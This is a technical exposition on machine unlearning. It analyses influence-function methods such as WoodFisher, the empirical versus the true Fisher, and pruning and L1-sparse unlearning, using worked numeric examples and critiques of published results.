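### Four numbers, and why the weights must sum to one

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the model is a single value θ, and the loss on each number is half the squared distance from θ. The average loss is lowest when θ is the mean, 4. The gradient for each number is θ minus that number, so at θ = 4 the gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6. The curvature is 1 everywhere.

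When we remove the 10, the average gradient over the three retained numbers is 2, so the step is −2 and the value moves from 4 to 2. Retraining would give exactly the same value, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

In earlier derivations of influence unlearning, the total weight falls. Each retained number keeps its weight of 1/4 and the weight of the 10 drops to 0, so only the 10 contributes to the step. The step is 1/4 × (−6) = −1.5, and the value moves only to 2.5.

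The formula gives the wrong answer here because dropping a quarter of the total weight also reduces the curvature from 1 to 0.75, but the formula still divides by 1. Dividing −1.5 by 0.75 would give the right answer, −2. Making the weights sum to one also fixes the error, because it raises the weights of the retained numbers until the total curvature is back at 1.

Jia and colleagues report that normalised weights can improve unlearning in practice, but they explain it differently. They compare the squared size of the change in the example weights, which is k without normalisation and k/(N(N − k)) with it, and conclude that the unnormalised approximation gets worse as k grows. But these figures are on different scales, because the unnormalised weights start at 1 and the normalised weights start at 1/N. On a common scale they are k/N² and k/(N(N − k)), so the normalised change is slightly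 larger, and the benefit can't come from a smaller change in the weights.

Normalising the step has a modest benefit for most deletions. At a minimum of the training loss, the normalised and unnormalised steps point in the same direction, but the unnormalised one is (N − k)/N times as long. It is therefore 10% too short when removing one class of CIFAR-10 and almost exactly the right length when removing a single image.

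### Building the inverse one gradient at a time

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 10¹⁴ entries. Singh and Alistarh approximate it with the empirical Fisher. They take the gradient g of each of m training examples, compute the outer product g gᵀ, which is the matrix of all products between pairs of g's entries, and average the m matrices. They then add damping, a small positive constant λ along the diagonal, because an average of a few hundred outer products is never invertible in a network with millions of weights.

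The calculation starts from the damping alone and adds one gradient at a time:

F₀ = λI, and F_n = F_{n−1} + (1/m) g_n g_nᵀ.

Each addition changes the matrix along a single direction. For changes of this kind, the Woodbury identity gives the new inverse directly from the old one:

F_n⁻¹ = F_{n−1}⁻¹ − (F_{n−1}⁻¹ g_n g_nᵀ F_{n−1}⁻¹) / (m + g_nᵀ F_{n−1}⁻¹ g_n).

The starting inverse is I/λ, so the procedure never inverts a large matrix. Singh and Alistarh write the recurrence for the whole dataset, but they found that 100 to 400 examples were typically enough for pruning.

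For a network with d weights, direct inversion takes on the order of d³ operations, and the recurrence over m gradients takes m × d². With ten million weights and 400 gradients, the recurrence still needs about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations. For large networks, Singh and Alistarh therefore keep only square blocks of c × c entries along the diagonal and treat all other entries as zero, which reduces the number of operations to about m × c × d. With blocks of 1,000 weights, the same network needs about 4 × 10¹². However, the estimate then ignores every interaction between weights in different blocks. In a small network with about 300,000 weights, pruning accuracy rose steadily as they enlarged the blocks from 20 weights to 37,000.

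Influence unlearning could avoid the blocks because it needs only the product of the inverse and one vector, the difference between the two average gradients, whereas pruning needs individual entries of the inverse. An equivalent form of the Woodbury identity gives this product from the m stored gradients and an m × m matrix. For ten million weights, storing 400 gradients takes about 16 gigabytes.

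In outline, an owner would run the method as follows:

1. Put the original model in evaluation mode and compute the average gradient on all the data and on the retain set.
2. Draw a few hundred training examples and compute the gradient of each one separately.
3. Choose the damping and run the recurrence.
4. Multiply the estimated inverse by the difference between the two averages from the first step.
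5. Multiply the result by a tuned constant and add it to the original weights.

Published baseline code may compute the inverse in other ways, which a later section covers.

### Why the step needs a tuned length

The last step in that list matters a great deal, as the four numbers show. Their gradients are 3, 2, 1 and −6. With damping of 1, the recurrence runs like this:

| Gradient added | Curvature estimate | Its inverse |
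|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 3.25 | 0.308 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 4.50 | 0.222 |
| −6 | 13.50 | 0.074 |

The true curvature is 1, so the estimate is 13.5 times too large. This shrinks the step from −2 to −2/13.5, or about −0.15, and the value moves only from 4 to about 3.85. Applying this update would remove almost nothing. Multiplying the step by 13.5 gives the right answer, but the recurrence doesn't provide that number.

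The constant does not carry over to other data either. If every number were ten times larger, the true curvature would still be 1, so the correct step would grow tenfold to −20. But the squared gradients would be a hundred times larger, which would raise the curvature estimate to 1,251 and shrink the estimated step almost tenfold, to about −0.016.

Singh and Alistarh knew about the difference in scale. They compared the Hessian and the empirical Fisher for a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 and found that the two had the same visible structure, even after a single epoch of training, but entries of different sizes. They concluded that the empirical Fisher is roughly proportional to the Hessian, which is good enough if the application does not depend on scale or the user is willing to tune the scale.

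To prune a weight w_q, WoodFisher changes the other weights by −w_q times a column of the estimated inverse, divided by a diagonal entry of the same inverse. If the whole estimate is 13.5 times too large, the error cancels in this division. It doesn't cancel in influence unlearning, where the step is the inverse times a gradient. WoodFisher's success in pruning is therefore weaker evidence for its use in unlearning than it looks.

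Averaging gradients also changes the scale of the estimate. For a large network on ImageNet, Singh and Alistarh replaced individual gradients with averages over 100 examples to use more data with the same amount of computation. Near a minimum, the individual gradients largely cancel, so the outer product of such an average is about a hundred times smaller than that of a single gradient. Switching between the two versions therefore requires retuning the damping and the step length.

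The step length can be calculated as well as found by trial and error. If u is the proposed step and v is the difference between the two average gradients, the best multiplier for a quadratic loss is (u · v)/(u · Hu). Computing Hu takes much less computation than computing H itself, because it requires the curvature along only one direction. In the four-number example, the formula gives the correct multiplier, 13.5. It works only where the curvature along u is positive. With more than one weight, a poor estimate also turns the step in the wrong direction, which no multiplier can correct.

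Damping also affects the direction of the update. With 400 gradients and a block of 1,000 weights, the sampled gradients cover at most 400 of the block's 1,000 independent directions. In the other directions, the estimated inverse is 1/λ, where λ is the damping constant, so the update there is a plain gradient step with no correction for curvature. Heavy damping makes the whole update behave like a plain gradient step.

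### When the formula itself fails

Even with a perfect inverse, the derivation holds only if the loss has a unique minimum and training has reached it. A deep network's loss has many minima, and retraining may end in a different one, but the formula can only describe a small shift of the minimum near the original weights. Most training runs also stop before the gradient is zero.

Suppose training on the four numbers had stopped at 5. The gradients would be 4, 3, 2 and −5, averaging 1 on all the data and 3 on the retain set. The step is still −2, which moves the value to 3, while retraining gives 2. In this example the formula correctly estimates the effect of removing the 10 but leaves the original training error of 1. The unnormalised version does worse, reaching only 3.75. When the average gradient is not zero, its step need not point in the same direction as the normalised one.

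The Hessian must also have an inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026), a paper on controlling a model through its internal activations, notes that when a network has more weights than its data can determine, the Hessian is singular or indefinite and the classical formula is undefined. A singular Hessian has directions with no curvature, along which the weights can move without changing the loss. An indefinite one has directions in which the loss curves downwards, and along these a Newton step moves towards a maximum.

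The empirical Fisher never has negative curvature, and damping removes the flat directions, so WoodFisher always returns an answer, with no warning when the original formula has no meaning. In directions that were flat before damping, the size of the update depends entirely on the damping the owner chose.

The remaining assumption is that the forget set is small. The formula uses the curvature of all the data, although the retrained model depends only on the curvature of the retain set. Sun and Valaee (2026), in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*, start from the Hessian without the forget set and allow the full-data Hessian as a substitute only when the forget set is a small fraction of the data. The substitution makes no difference in the four-number example because every number contributes the same curvature, but usually some examples contribute more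 than others.

Fitting the line y = θx to the points (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), with half the squared error as the loss, gives a slope of 8/6, or about 1.33. Removing the third point should raise the slope to 2. The average curvature of the three points is 2, because the third point contributes 4 and the others 1 each. The normalised step is therefore 0.67/2 = 0.33, which raises the slope only to 1.67. With the retain set's curvature, which is 1, the step would be 0.67 and the slope would be exactly 2.

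Whether a forget set is small enough for the estimate to hold depends on how much curvature it contributes as well as its number of examples. A random 10% of the data should have roughly the same average curvature as the rest, but a whole class may have a different average. Removing a class also changes the task, so the weights have to move further and the rates that the formula holds fixed are more likely to become inaccurate.

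### The dispute over the empirical Fisher

WoodFisher also assumes that the empirical Fisher is proportional to the Hessian. In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that the usual reasons for believing this are unsound.

The empirical Fisher and the true Fisher both average outer products of gradients, but they use different labels. The empirical Fisher uses the labels in the training data, while the true Fisher uses labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions. For standard losses such as cross-entropy, the true Fisher equals the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is the Hessian without the part that comes from the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of its weights. That part shrinks as the model fits the data better, so the true Fisher approaches the Hessian.

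The empirical Fisher matches the true one only if the model can represent the real distribution of labels and has enough data, relative to its capacity, to learn it. For example, suppose a classifier gives one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on each of ten images. The curvature in the logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for each image, whatever the labels are. The squared gradient is 0.01 when the classifier is right and 0.81 when it is wrong. If it is right on nine of the ten images, the average squared gradient is also 0.09. If it is right on all ten, the average is 0.01, a ninth of the true curvature.

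Overparameterised networks are usually in the second situation on their training data, because they fit nearly all of it. Kunstner and colleagues point out that the empirical Fisher then goes towards zero while the Hessian generally does not. A later section discusses this problem along with the model's training. The estimate is too small in this case, whereas it was too large in the example with the four numbers, because squared loss corresponds to a variance of 1 and the actual variance was 12.5. High accuracy does not guarantee that the estimate is accurate. In one of Kunstner and colleagues' logistic regression demonstrations, the empirical Fisher was accurate for a model with 73% accuracy and badly wrong for models with at least 85%.

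Kunstner and colleagues also used the empirical Fisher and the true Fisher to adjust gradient steps on small standard datasets, with damping in both cases. The empirical Fisher did well on one dataset. On a second, it gave a reasonable direction but steps of a poor size. On a third, a dataset of Boston house prices, its direction was at times almost opposite to the true Fisher's. They recommend the true Fisher in virtually all cases.

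Singh and Alistarh reply that the objection about vanishing gradients assumes each example's gradient disappears in a well-trained network, which they did not observe in their experiments. They also reply that a few hundred samples were enough for their applications. When they tested the estimate directly on a small residual network, it accurately predicted the training loss along three directions that matter for pruning.

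The reply is convincing for pruning, where their results were strong and the scale cancels, but less so for unlearning. Whether gradients vanish depends on how long and how hard the particular network was trained, and neither of the reply's points addresses the objection about the distribution of labels. They also found that the two matrices differ in scale, which is enough to make an untuned influence step the wrong size.

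The true Fisher would be easy to substitute in principle. The recurrence stays the same, and the owner draws each label from the model's predicted probabilities before computing the gradient. In the four-number example, the true Fisher is exactly 1. With damping of 1 the total is 2, so the value moves to 3, and with less damping the value gets close to 2. Singh and Alistarh consider the true Fisher more compute-intensive because it needs additional backward passes for sampled labels. Kunstner and colleagues answer that one sampled label per example already gives an unbiased estimate with the same amount of compute. That estimate can still be imprecise, because a very confident model almost always draws the label it already predicts, so a few hundred samples could miss most of the curvature.

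### How well influence estimates predict retraining

Researchers tested influence formulas in deep networks well before the formulas became an unlearning baseline. Researchers mainly used them to explain predictions, by estimating how the loss on one test image would change without a particular training image. This estimate requires the same inverse Hessian as unlearning.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared such estimates with actual retraining. They began with a dataset of iris flowers and a network small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. When they trained with weight decay, the estimated and actual effects had a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means that both put the training examples in the same order. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so they had to add damping, and the correlation fell to 0.51. The lengths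 of the estimated weight changes also differed much more from the real ones. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks also did worse.

These results used the exact inverse, so their errors come from the formula itself. Using a common sampling-based estimate of the inverse instead lowered the correlations only slightly, though the difference grew with depth.

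For larger networks, Basu and colleagues chose a test image, took the 40 training images estimated to influence it most, and removed each in turn. After each removal, they continued training from the original weights for 6% of the original number of steps, which in their checks gave results close to retraining from scratch. The table lists the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits.

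| Network | MNIST, test image with the highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

A network with 2,600 weights reached correlations of 0.87 and 0.82 on MNIST, so the method can work well when the model is small. ResNet-18, the network in Jia and colleagues' main unlearning experiments, never exceeded 0.42 in these tests with weight decay. Weight decay did not reliably improve the estimates, since ResNet-18 reached 0.69 without it for the highest-loss image on CIFAR-10. The estimates on CIFAR-100 were poor throughout.

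Part of the disagreement may come from the retraining results rather than the estimates. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images that Basu and colleagues chose. But when they trained the original model for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of those images fell by 0.68. A change of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph. They suggest measuring the effect of groups of examples instead, which is closer to what unlearning needs.

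Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) followed up on this possibility in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. They repeated the validation in settings where the convexity assumption holds, then examined the metrics and procedures behind the reports of fragility. Their concern is fair, since a low correlation with a noisy reference is weak evidence about the quality of the estimate.

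These tests are only indirect evidence about unlearning. A rank correlation ignores scale, which is a major source of error in a WoodFisher step, and the tests cover individual images rather than the thousands in a typical forget set. Even so, they give little reason to expect an unadjusted step to bring a deep network close to its retrained weights. By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treated the original formula's poor practical performance as an established empirical result.

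### A defence that changes the target

The most influential defence accepts that influence functions predict retraining badly and argues that they predict something else well. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) proves that an influence estimate with a damped Gauss-Newton matrix equals the linearised solution of a different problem, even if training stopped before reaching a minimum. The solution of the full problem is the proximal Bregman response function. For removing a forget set, it is the set of weights that minimises

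(average change in outputs on all the training data) − (1/N) × (total loss on the forget set) + (λ/2) × (squared distance from the original weights).

The first term measures the change with a Bregman divergence. For squared loss, this is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. For cross-entropy, it is the KL divergence from the original model's probabilities to the new ones, which SCRUB also uses to keep the student close to its teacher. The problem is therefore to raise the loss on the forget set while keeping the outputs and weights close to the original model's.

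Later work has largely adopted this view. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix to trace language models' behaviour to their training text. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) tests its estimates for groups of examples against the full, nonlinear response function rather than the effect of changing the training loss.

This is a good defence of influence functions for explaining a model, but it helps unlearning much less, because the usual reference there is the retrained model. In the four-number example, the response function gives 2 when training has converged and there is no damping, which matches retraining. If training had stopped at 5, it would give 3.33. With a converged model and damping of 1, it gives 3.14. An estimate could match 3.33 or 3.14 exactly and still leave some of the influence of the 10 in place.

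The proof covers the Gauss-Newton matrix, not the empirical Fisher that WoodFisher uses, so the defence does not automatically extend to WoodFisher. For standard classification losses, it would apply if the method used the true Fisher instead.

### Better estimates from 2024 to 2026

Sun and Valaee describe a practical dilemma. A reliable influence estimate needs an exact product with the inverse Hessian, which is feasible only for fairly small models. An approximate product adds a second error to a formula that is already approximate. Recent work tries to reduce one error or the other.

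The choice of examples for the curvature estimate is one source of error. With three of the four numbers and damping of 1, the Fisher estimate ranges from 5.67, if the sample leaves out the 10, to 17.33, if it leaves out the 3. Koh, Lyu and colleagues found that random samples make estimates inconsistent in real networks too (*Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling*, 2024). Their best alternative draws images for each class with probabilities based on the model's scores for that class.

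They tested it by removing one CIFAR-10 class from VGG11, a convolutional network, and averaged 25 runs. Each run scored higher for low accuracy on the removed class and high accuracy on the others. The new sampler needed 900 images to match the best result that random sampling reached with 1,300. The method estimated a Hessian rather than an empirical Fisher, so the gain may not carry over exactly, but a WoodFisher estimate from 100 to 400 random examples also depends on which examples are drawn. The random sampler caught up as the number of images grew, so one way to check whether a sample is large enough is to repeat the estimate with a different sample and see how much the step changes.

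Sun and Valaee avoid approximating the inverse. They rewrite the problem so that the matrix has one row for each combination of a training example and a model output, instead of one for each weight. The computation needed to solve it then doesn't depend on the size of the network, and it shrinks as the forget set grows. This suits a large model with little data. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the matrix would have 500,000 rows and take about a terabyte to store. The method also applies only to models that behave like their own linear approximation throughout training, which many deep networks do not.

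Repeated deletions are a separate problem because each one changes the Hessian. In *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis*, Thakur, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compute a normal damped step for the first example, then rescale that step for later examples that resemble the first. They report an 82-fold speed-up over standard influence unlearning.

The derivation has weaknesses that the speed-up doesn't offset. To update the Hessian after a deletion, Thakur and colleagues subtract the outer product of the deleted example's gradient instead of the example's own Hessian, which the exact calculation would subtract. In the four-number example, the total curvature is 4, and removing the 10 should leave 3. Their substitute subtracts 36 and leaves −32. It works worst for unusual examples with large gradients. Removing poisoned data is one of their intended uses, and such data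 may well include these examples.

Their formula also makes the second step (α + 1)/(1 − s) times as long as the first, where α is the correlation between the two examples and s measures the first example's influence on its own loss. For two identical examples in a large dataset, α is 1 and s is close to zero. The second step is then about twice as long as the first, although the two deletions should move the weights by nearly the same amount. The error arises because the derivation uses the whole dataset's Hessian to estimate how one example's gradient has changed.

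*IMU* (Fan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) requires less of the estimate because it computes influence only for the last layer and uses it only to decide how strongly gradient ascent should act on each forgotten example. Treating the earlier layers as fixed makes the problem convex, much like logistic regression. As in pruning, an error in overall scale cancels out, here because the method normalises the ascent strengths. The paper reports the same degree of forgetting as ascent that treats all examples alike, and on average 30% better performance on everything else. The method needs no retained data, but the algorithm as stated updates only the last layer, so whatever the earlier layers learned from the forget set remains in the network.

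## How to unlearn with an L1 penalty or a pruned network

Jia and colleagues propose two ways of using sparsity, the share of a network's weights that are zero. One is to prune the network before unlearning, and the other is to fine-tune it with an L1 penalty. In most papers that list "L1-sparse" as a baseline, the name refers to the penalty, which leaves the network dense.

### Pruning first

A pruned network comes with a mask, which holds a 1 for every weight that is kept and a 0 for every weight fixed at zero. At 95% sparsity, roughly 560,000 of ResNet-18's about 11 million weights remain. The owner then applies an unlearning method, such as fine-tuning or influence unlearning, which updates only the remaining weights and leaves the mask unchanged.

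On CIFAR-10 with class forgetting, fine-tuning's average gap fell from 25.78 on the dense network to 11.50 at 95% sparsity. However, Jia and colleagues compare each unlearned model with a retrained model of the same sparsity. The sparse retrained model had a test accuracy of 91.80%, against 94.83% for the dense one, so the gap doesn't include the 3 points lost to pruning. At 99% sparsity, better forgetting also began to reduce accuracy within the sparse models.

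The benefit may not extend to language models. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparsity-Aware Unlearning for Large Language Models* that existing unlearning methods work much worse on sparse models, because these methods need to update all the weights and pruning has frozen many of them.

### How to choose the weights to prune

Jia and colleagues tested three pruning methods, looking for one that depends as little as possible on the forget set, keeps test accuracy and needs little computation.

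One-shot magnitude pruning ranks the trained network's weights by absolute value and sets the smallest to zero until the network reaches the target sparsity. It takes the least computation of the three. It depends on the forget set, because those examples helped determine which weights ended up small, but it uses the trained weights only once.

SynFlow, short for synaptic flow pruning, chooses which weights to keep before training and uses no data. It scores each weight by multiplying the absolute weights along every path through the network that uses it, then adding up the products. A weight on many strong paths scores highly and is kept. The forget set can't influence this choice, but the owner must decide to prune before training the original model.

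Iterative magnitude pruning trains the network, removes a fraction of the smallest weights, resets the rest to their early values and trains again. If each round removes a fifth of the remaining weights, reaching 95% sparsity takes 14 rounds. This method usually gives the most accurate sparse network, and it had the best test accuracy in Jia and colleagues' experiments.

Iterative pruning did not help unlearning. After fine-tuning, networks pruned by SynFlow or in one shot had a higher forget error and membership score than the dense network. Iteratively pruned networks showed no such gain, and their unlearning scores got worse as sparsity increased. Jia and colleagues think this is because the method depends heavily on the training data. Every round selects weights using a network trained on the forget set, so the final mask suits those examples too, and fine-tuning cannot change the mask.

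This explanation is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate it, because iterative pruning also produces a more accurate network, which may be harder to make forget for other reasons. Running iterative pruning on the retain set alone would separate the two explanations. The scores should improve if they were poor because the mask depended on the forget set.

Jia and colleagues use one-shot pruning by default because it generally came closer to the retrained model than SynFlow. The reported unlearning times exclude preparing the sparse network. The settings for all three pruning methods include 182 training epochs on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning took a quarter of a minute per epoch, and at that rate 182 epochs would take about 46 minutes, slightly more than the 43 minutes for retraining the dense network without the forgotten class. Pruning first therefore saves time only if the owner wanted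 a sparse network anyway or expects to use the same one for several deletion requests.

### Traces of deleted data in the mask

Jia and colleagues keep the mask fixed during unlearning. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, object that the mask was itself learned from the deleted data. They pruned ResNet-18 iteratively to 60% sparsity, once with all the training data and once with 5% of it deleted. Only about 58% of the pruned positions overlapped. They conclude that deleted data affect which weights are pruned, and that people should be able to have this influence removed too.

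The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If "overlap" means the share of one network's pruned positions that the other also pruned, two random masks that each prune 60% of the weights would overlap by 60%. The two networks then agreed no more than chance would predict, and removing 5% of the data is unlikely to explain so little agreement. If "overlap" means the shared positions divided by all positions pruned in either network, chance would give 43%, and the masks agreed somewhat more than that. Either way, the comparison needs a control network pruned on the full data after training with a different seed or batch order, because ordinary variation between training runs could explain the difference.

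Their general point still holds, because magnitude pruning chooses which weights to remove by their trained magnitudes, and those depend on the data. It is unclear how much of a mask depends on a particular forget set, and whether anyone could recover information about that set from the mask.

To remove the influence, Xiao and colleagues propose "un-pruning", which wraps around any unlearning method:

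1. Give the pruned weights non-zero values again, either random ones or those they had before training.
2. Run the unlearning method on the full network.
3. Restore a set percentage of the weights, choosing those with the largest absolute values, and set the others back to zero.
4. Repeat, then prune once more to return to the original sparsity.

Most unlearning methods leave a weight at zero if it starts there, so the first step matters. The target is a network retrained and pruned again on the retain set. Using the weights' original starting values gave masks closer to the target's than random values did.

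Xiao and colleagues tried six unlearning methods inside this loop, including SCRUB and WoodFisher. One of their measures is a KL divergence from the target network, which should be lower after un-pruning:

| Method inside the loop | 40% sparsity | 60% sparsity | 95% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original sparse network) | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| WoodFisher | 19.06 | 19.68 | 21.79 |
| SCRUB | 19.04 | 19.57 | 21.54 |
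| Fisher forgetting | 16.47 | 16.85 | 15.09 |

Fisher forgetting, which adds random noise to the weights, made a clear difference. SCRUB made almost none, and WoodFisher's figures are identical to the original network's. An influence step that is far too short could explain WoodFisher's result, though the table alone isn't enough to confirm this.

The agreement between masks is similarly hard to interpret. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, un-pruning with WoodFisher gave a mask whose surviving positions had an intersection over union of 45.78% with the target's. Random masks at the same 41% sparsity would reach about 42%. On ImageNet, at 19% sparsity, the overlap was 84.22%, well above the 68% expected by chance. But neither result includes the original mask's overlap with the target, so they don't show that un-pruning brought the mask closer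 to it.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to reconstruct training images from a sparse ResNet-18. The distance between reconstructed and real images rose from 5,295 for the original network to 5,786 after un-pruning with 20% of the data deleted. Un-pruning changes the surviving weights along with the mask, so the increase doesn't show that the mask held the information.

An owner who is worried about the mask can simply use SynFlow, whose mask contains no information about any training example, or unlearn on the dense network and prune afterwards. Pruning afterwards keeps the forget set out of the pruning step, but any influence left in the weights can still affect the result.

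### An error bound for gradient ascent on a sparse network

Jia and colleagues support pruning with a theoretical result about gradient ascent and the removal of a single training example. The result extends an earlier analysis of dense networks.

The numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 from the influence example illustrate what the result measures. Suppose a model with one weight θ starts at 0 and takes one training step on each number, beginning with the 10, at a learning rate of 0.1. The first step moves θ to 1, and the other three take it to 1.29. Gradient ascent then adds back the gradient from the first step, which moves θ to 0.29. Retraining from 0 on only 1, 2 and 3 would have moved θ to 0.56.

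The error of 0.27 comes from the later steps. Each step pulls θ towards its own number, which removes a tenth of the shift that remains from the 10. By the end, only 0.73 of the original shift of 1 was left, but gradient ascent subtracted the full 1. In general, removing an example's own gradient doesn't remove its effect on later gradients.

For a sparse network, Jia and colleagues bound this error by a quantity of the order

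η² × t × ‖m ⊙ (θ_t − θ_0)‖ × σ(m),

where η is the learning rate and t is the number of training steps. The third factor is the distance that the surviving weights moved during training, since multiplying by the mask m drops the others. The last factor, σ(m), is the largest curvature of the loss among the surviving weights. Pruning can reduce both of these factors.

The reduction may be smaller than the sparsity suggests. If the distances that individual weights moved followed a normal distribution and pruning kept the 5% that moved furthest, those weights would account for about 28% of the total squared distance. Removing the other 95% would therefore reduce the distance in the bound by only about half. The remaining weights may also move further when the network is trained sparse than they would in the dense one.

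The derivation also seems to contain a slip. It replaces the sum of the gradients with the distance the weights moved, but under its own training formula, that distance is the learning rate times the sum. One factor of η should therefore cancel, leaving η × t instead of η² × t. In the example, the appendix's version of the bound, which includes a factor of one half, gives 0.02, and the corrected version gives 0.19. The actual error, 0.27, exceeds even the corrected bound because the derivation treats every step as an average one and the 10 is far from average. The slip doesn't change how the bound depends on the mask.

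The result requires the mask to be fixed before training, so that the same weights are absent throughout. The proof drops all terms with higher powers of the learning rate, which is safest for short runs with small steps. It doesn't cover removing thousands of examples together, fine-tuning or influence unlearning, and the evidence that sparsity helps in those cases is experimental.

The bound also does not apply to the L1 penalty, because L1-sparse unlearning uses no gradient ascent and has no mask. Setting every entry of the mask m to 1 only gives the bound for a dense network. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their L1 method has no provable guarantee.

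### Running L1-sparse unlearning

The method minimises

(average loss on the retain set) + γ × Σ |θ_j|, summed over all the weights j,

starting from the original model's weights. Here γ sets the strength of the penalty and has no connection with the γ in SCRUB. A typical run goes as follows:

1. Copy the original dense model and collect the retain set with its labels.
2. At the start of each epoch, set the penalty strength from the schedule.
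3. For each batch of retained examples, take an ordinary gradient step on the loss plus the penalty.
4. Stop after a fixed number of epochs, and keep every weight.

Jia and colleagues searched for γ between 0.00001 and 0.1 and settled on about 0.0005. Because the results can be sensitive to this value, they tried three schedules, which set the penalty strength at epoch t of T to γ (constant), (2t/T)γ (growing) or (2 − 2t/T)γ (decaying). The growing and decaying schedules average roughly γ over the run, so the three differ mainly in when they apply the penalty.

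The table below gives their results for forgetting a random 10% of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, alongside those for plain fine-tuning. The last column is the test error minus the forget error.

| Method | Forget error | Membership score | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Average gap | Test error minus forget error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 5.41% | 13.12% | 100.00% | 94.42% | 0 | 0.17 |
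| Fine-tuning | 6.83% | 14.97% | 96.61% | 90.13% | 2.74 | 3.04 |
| L1, constant | 6.60% | 14.64% | 96.51% | 87.30% | 3.33 | 6.10 |
| L1, growing | 3.80% | 8.75% | 97.13% | 90.63% | 3.16 | 5.57 |
| L1, decaying | 5.35% | 12.71% | 97.39% | 91.26% | 1.56 | 3.39 |

The decaying schedule is clearly the best of the three. Its forget error is within 0.06 points of the retrained model's, but it loses about 3 points of test accuracy. The constant and growing schedules have larger average gaps than fine-tuning with no penalty, so a comparison that runs "L1-sparse" with a constant penalty may understate how well the method works as designed.

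Jia and colleagues infer that it is better to promote sparsity early and then focus on accuracy. This fits the success of the decaying schedule, since the later epochs can repair the penalty's damage. But it doesn't explain why the growing schedule, which applies most of its penalty at the end, kept 3.33 points more test accuracy than the constant one. All three schedules used about the same γ, and a constant penalty might do better with a value chosen for it.

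The decaying L1 model's forget error seems to nearly match the retrained model's because two faults offset each other. The model retains some memory of the forgotten images, which lowers the error, and it has become less accurate in general, which raises it. When the forget set is a random sample, a model that never trained on it should do about as well on it as on test images, and the retrained model does. The decaying L1 model misclassifies 5.35% of the forgotten images but 8.74% of the test images, a slightly larger difference than for plain fine-tuning.

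In this experiment, the penalty improved on fine-tuning mostly by doing less damage. It lowered the forget error from 6.83% to 5.35%, which is closer to the reference but hardly a sign of more forgetting. Class forgetting gives much stronger evidence that the penalty can make a network forget. In that test, the penalty raised the forget error from fine-tuning's 22.53% to the required 100%, and test accuracy was 93.40%, only 1.43 points below the retrained model's.

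### How far the penalty shrinks a weight

The derivative of γ|θ| is γ for a positive weight and −γ for a negative one. In each gradient step, the penalty therefore moves the weight towards zero by the learning rate times γ, whatever the weight's size.

The published code for the paper, *Unlearn Sparse*, includes a fine-tuning command with a learning rate of 0.01 and ten epochs. With γ at 0.0005, one step removes 0.000005. Deleting 10% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images leaves 45,000, which is 176 batches of 256 per epoch and 1,760 steps in all. The total shrinkage is then

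0.0005 × 0.01 × 1,760 ≈ 0.009.

The command in the code removes 4,500 images. If those are a tenth of the training data, the retain set has 40,500 images and the estimate is about a tenth lower.

Momentum changes the result much more. It carries part of each update into the next. At a value of 0.9, a constant push grows to 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten times its original size, so the total shrinkage becomes about 0.09. Jia and colleagues used momentum of 0.9 when training their pruned networks, but the setting for the L1 method needs to be checked separately when reimplementing it.

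These amounts matter only relative to the size of the weights. A common initialisation scheme gives the weights in the widest layers of ResNet-18 a standard deviation of about 0.021. If the loss gradient did not counteract it, the penalty could shrink about a third of such weights to zero without momentum, and nearly all of them with momentum. Trained weights have a different distribution, so an owner should compare the expected shrinkage with the actual weights in each layer before starting.

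When batch normalisation follows a layer, as it does throughout ResNet-18, it cancels any change in the overall scale of that layer's weights, so halving them all would leave the output the same. The L1 penalty still has an effect because it reduces the size of every weight by the same amount. A weight of 0.01 loses most of its size while a weight of 0.2 loses less than a twentieth, which changes their relative importance.

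### Which weights resist

The estimate of 0.009 applies to a weight that can move without changing the loss on the retain set. For other weights, the gradient of that loss pulls back more strongly the further they move from their best value.

Suppose the retain loss for one weight is a quadratic with curvature h, and the weight starts at the minimum. The penalty moves the weight until the gradient of the retain loss balances γ, at a distance of γ/h. With h = 1 this distance is 0.0005, and the weight reaches it within a few hundred steps. With h = 0.01 the distance is 0.05, but 1,760 steps without momentum move the weight only about 0.008, nearly as far as a weight with h = 0. A ten-epoch run therefore separates weights that strongly affect the retain loss from the rest, but barely distinguishes weights that affect it slightly from weights that don't affect it at all. Some of the lost test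 accuracy probably comes from shrinking the weights that affect it slightly.

This also explains why the L1 penalty can work where fine-tuning alone stalls. If the original model already fits the retain set almost perfectly, the loss gradients are close to zero and fine-tuning barely changes the weights. The penalty's gradient doesn't depend on the loss, so it keeps shrinking weights that were useful only for the forgotten class.

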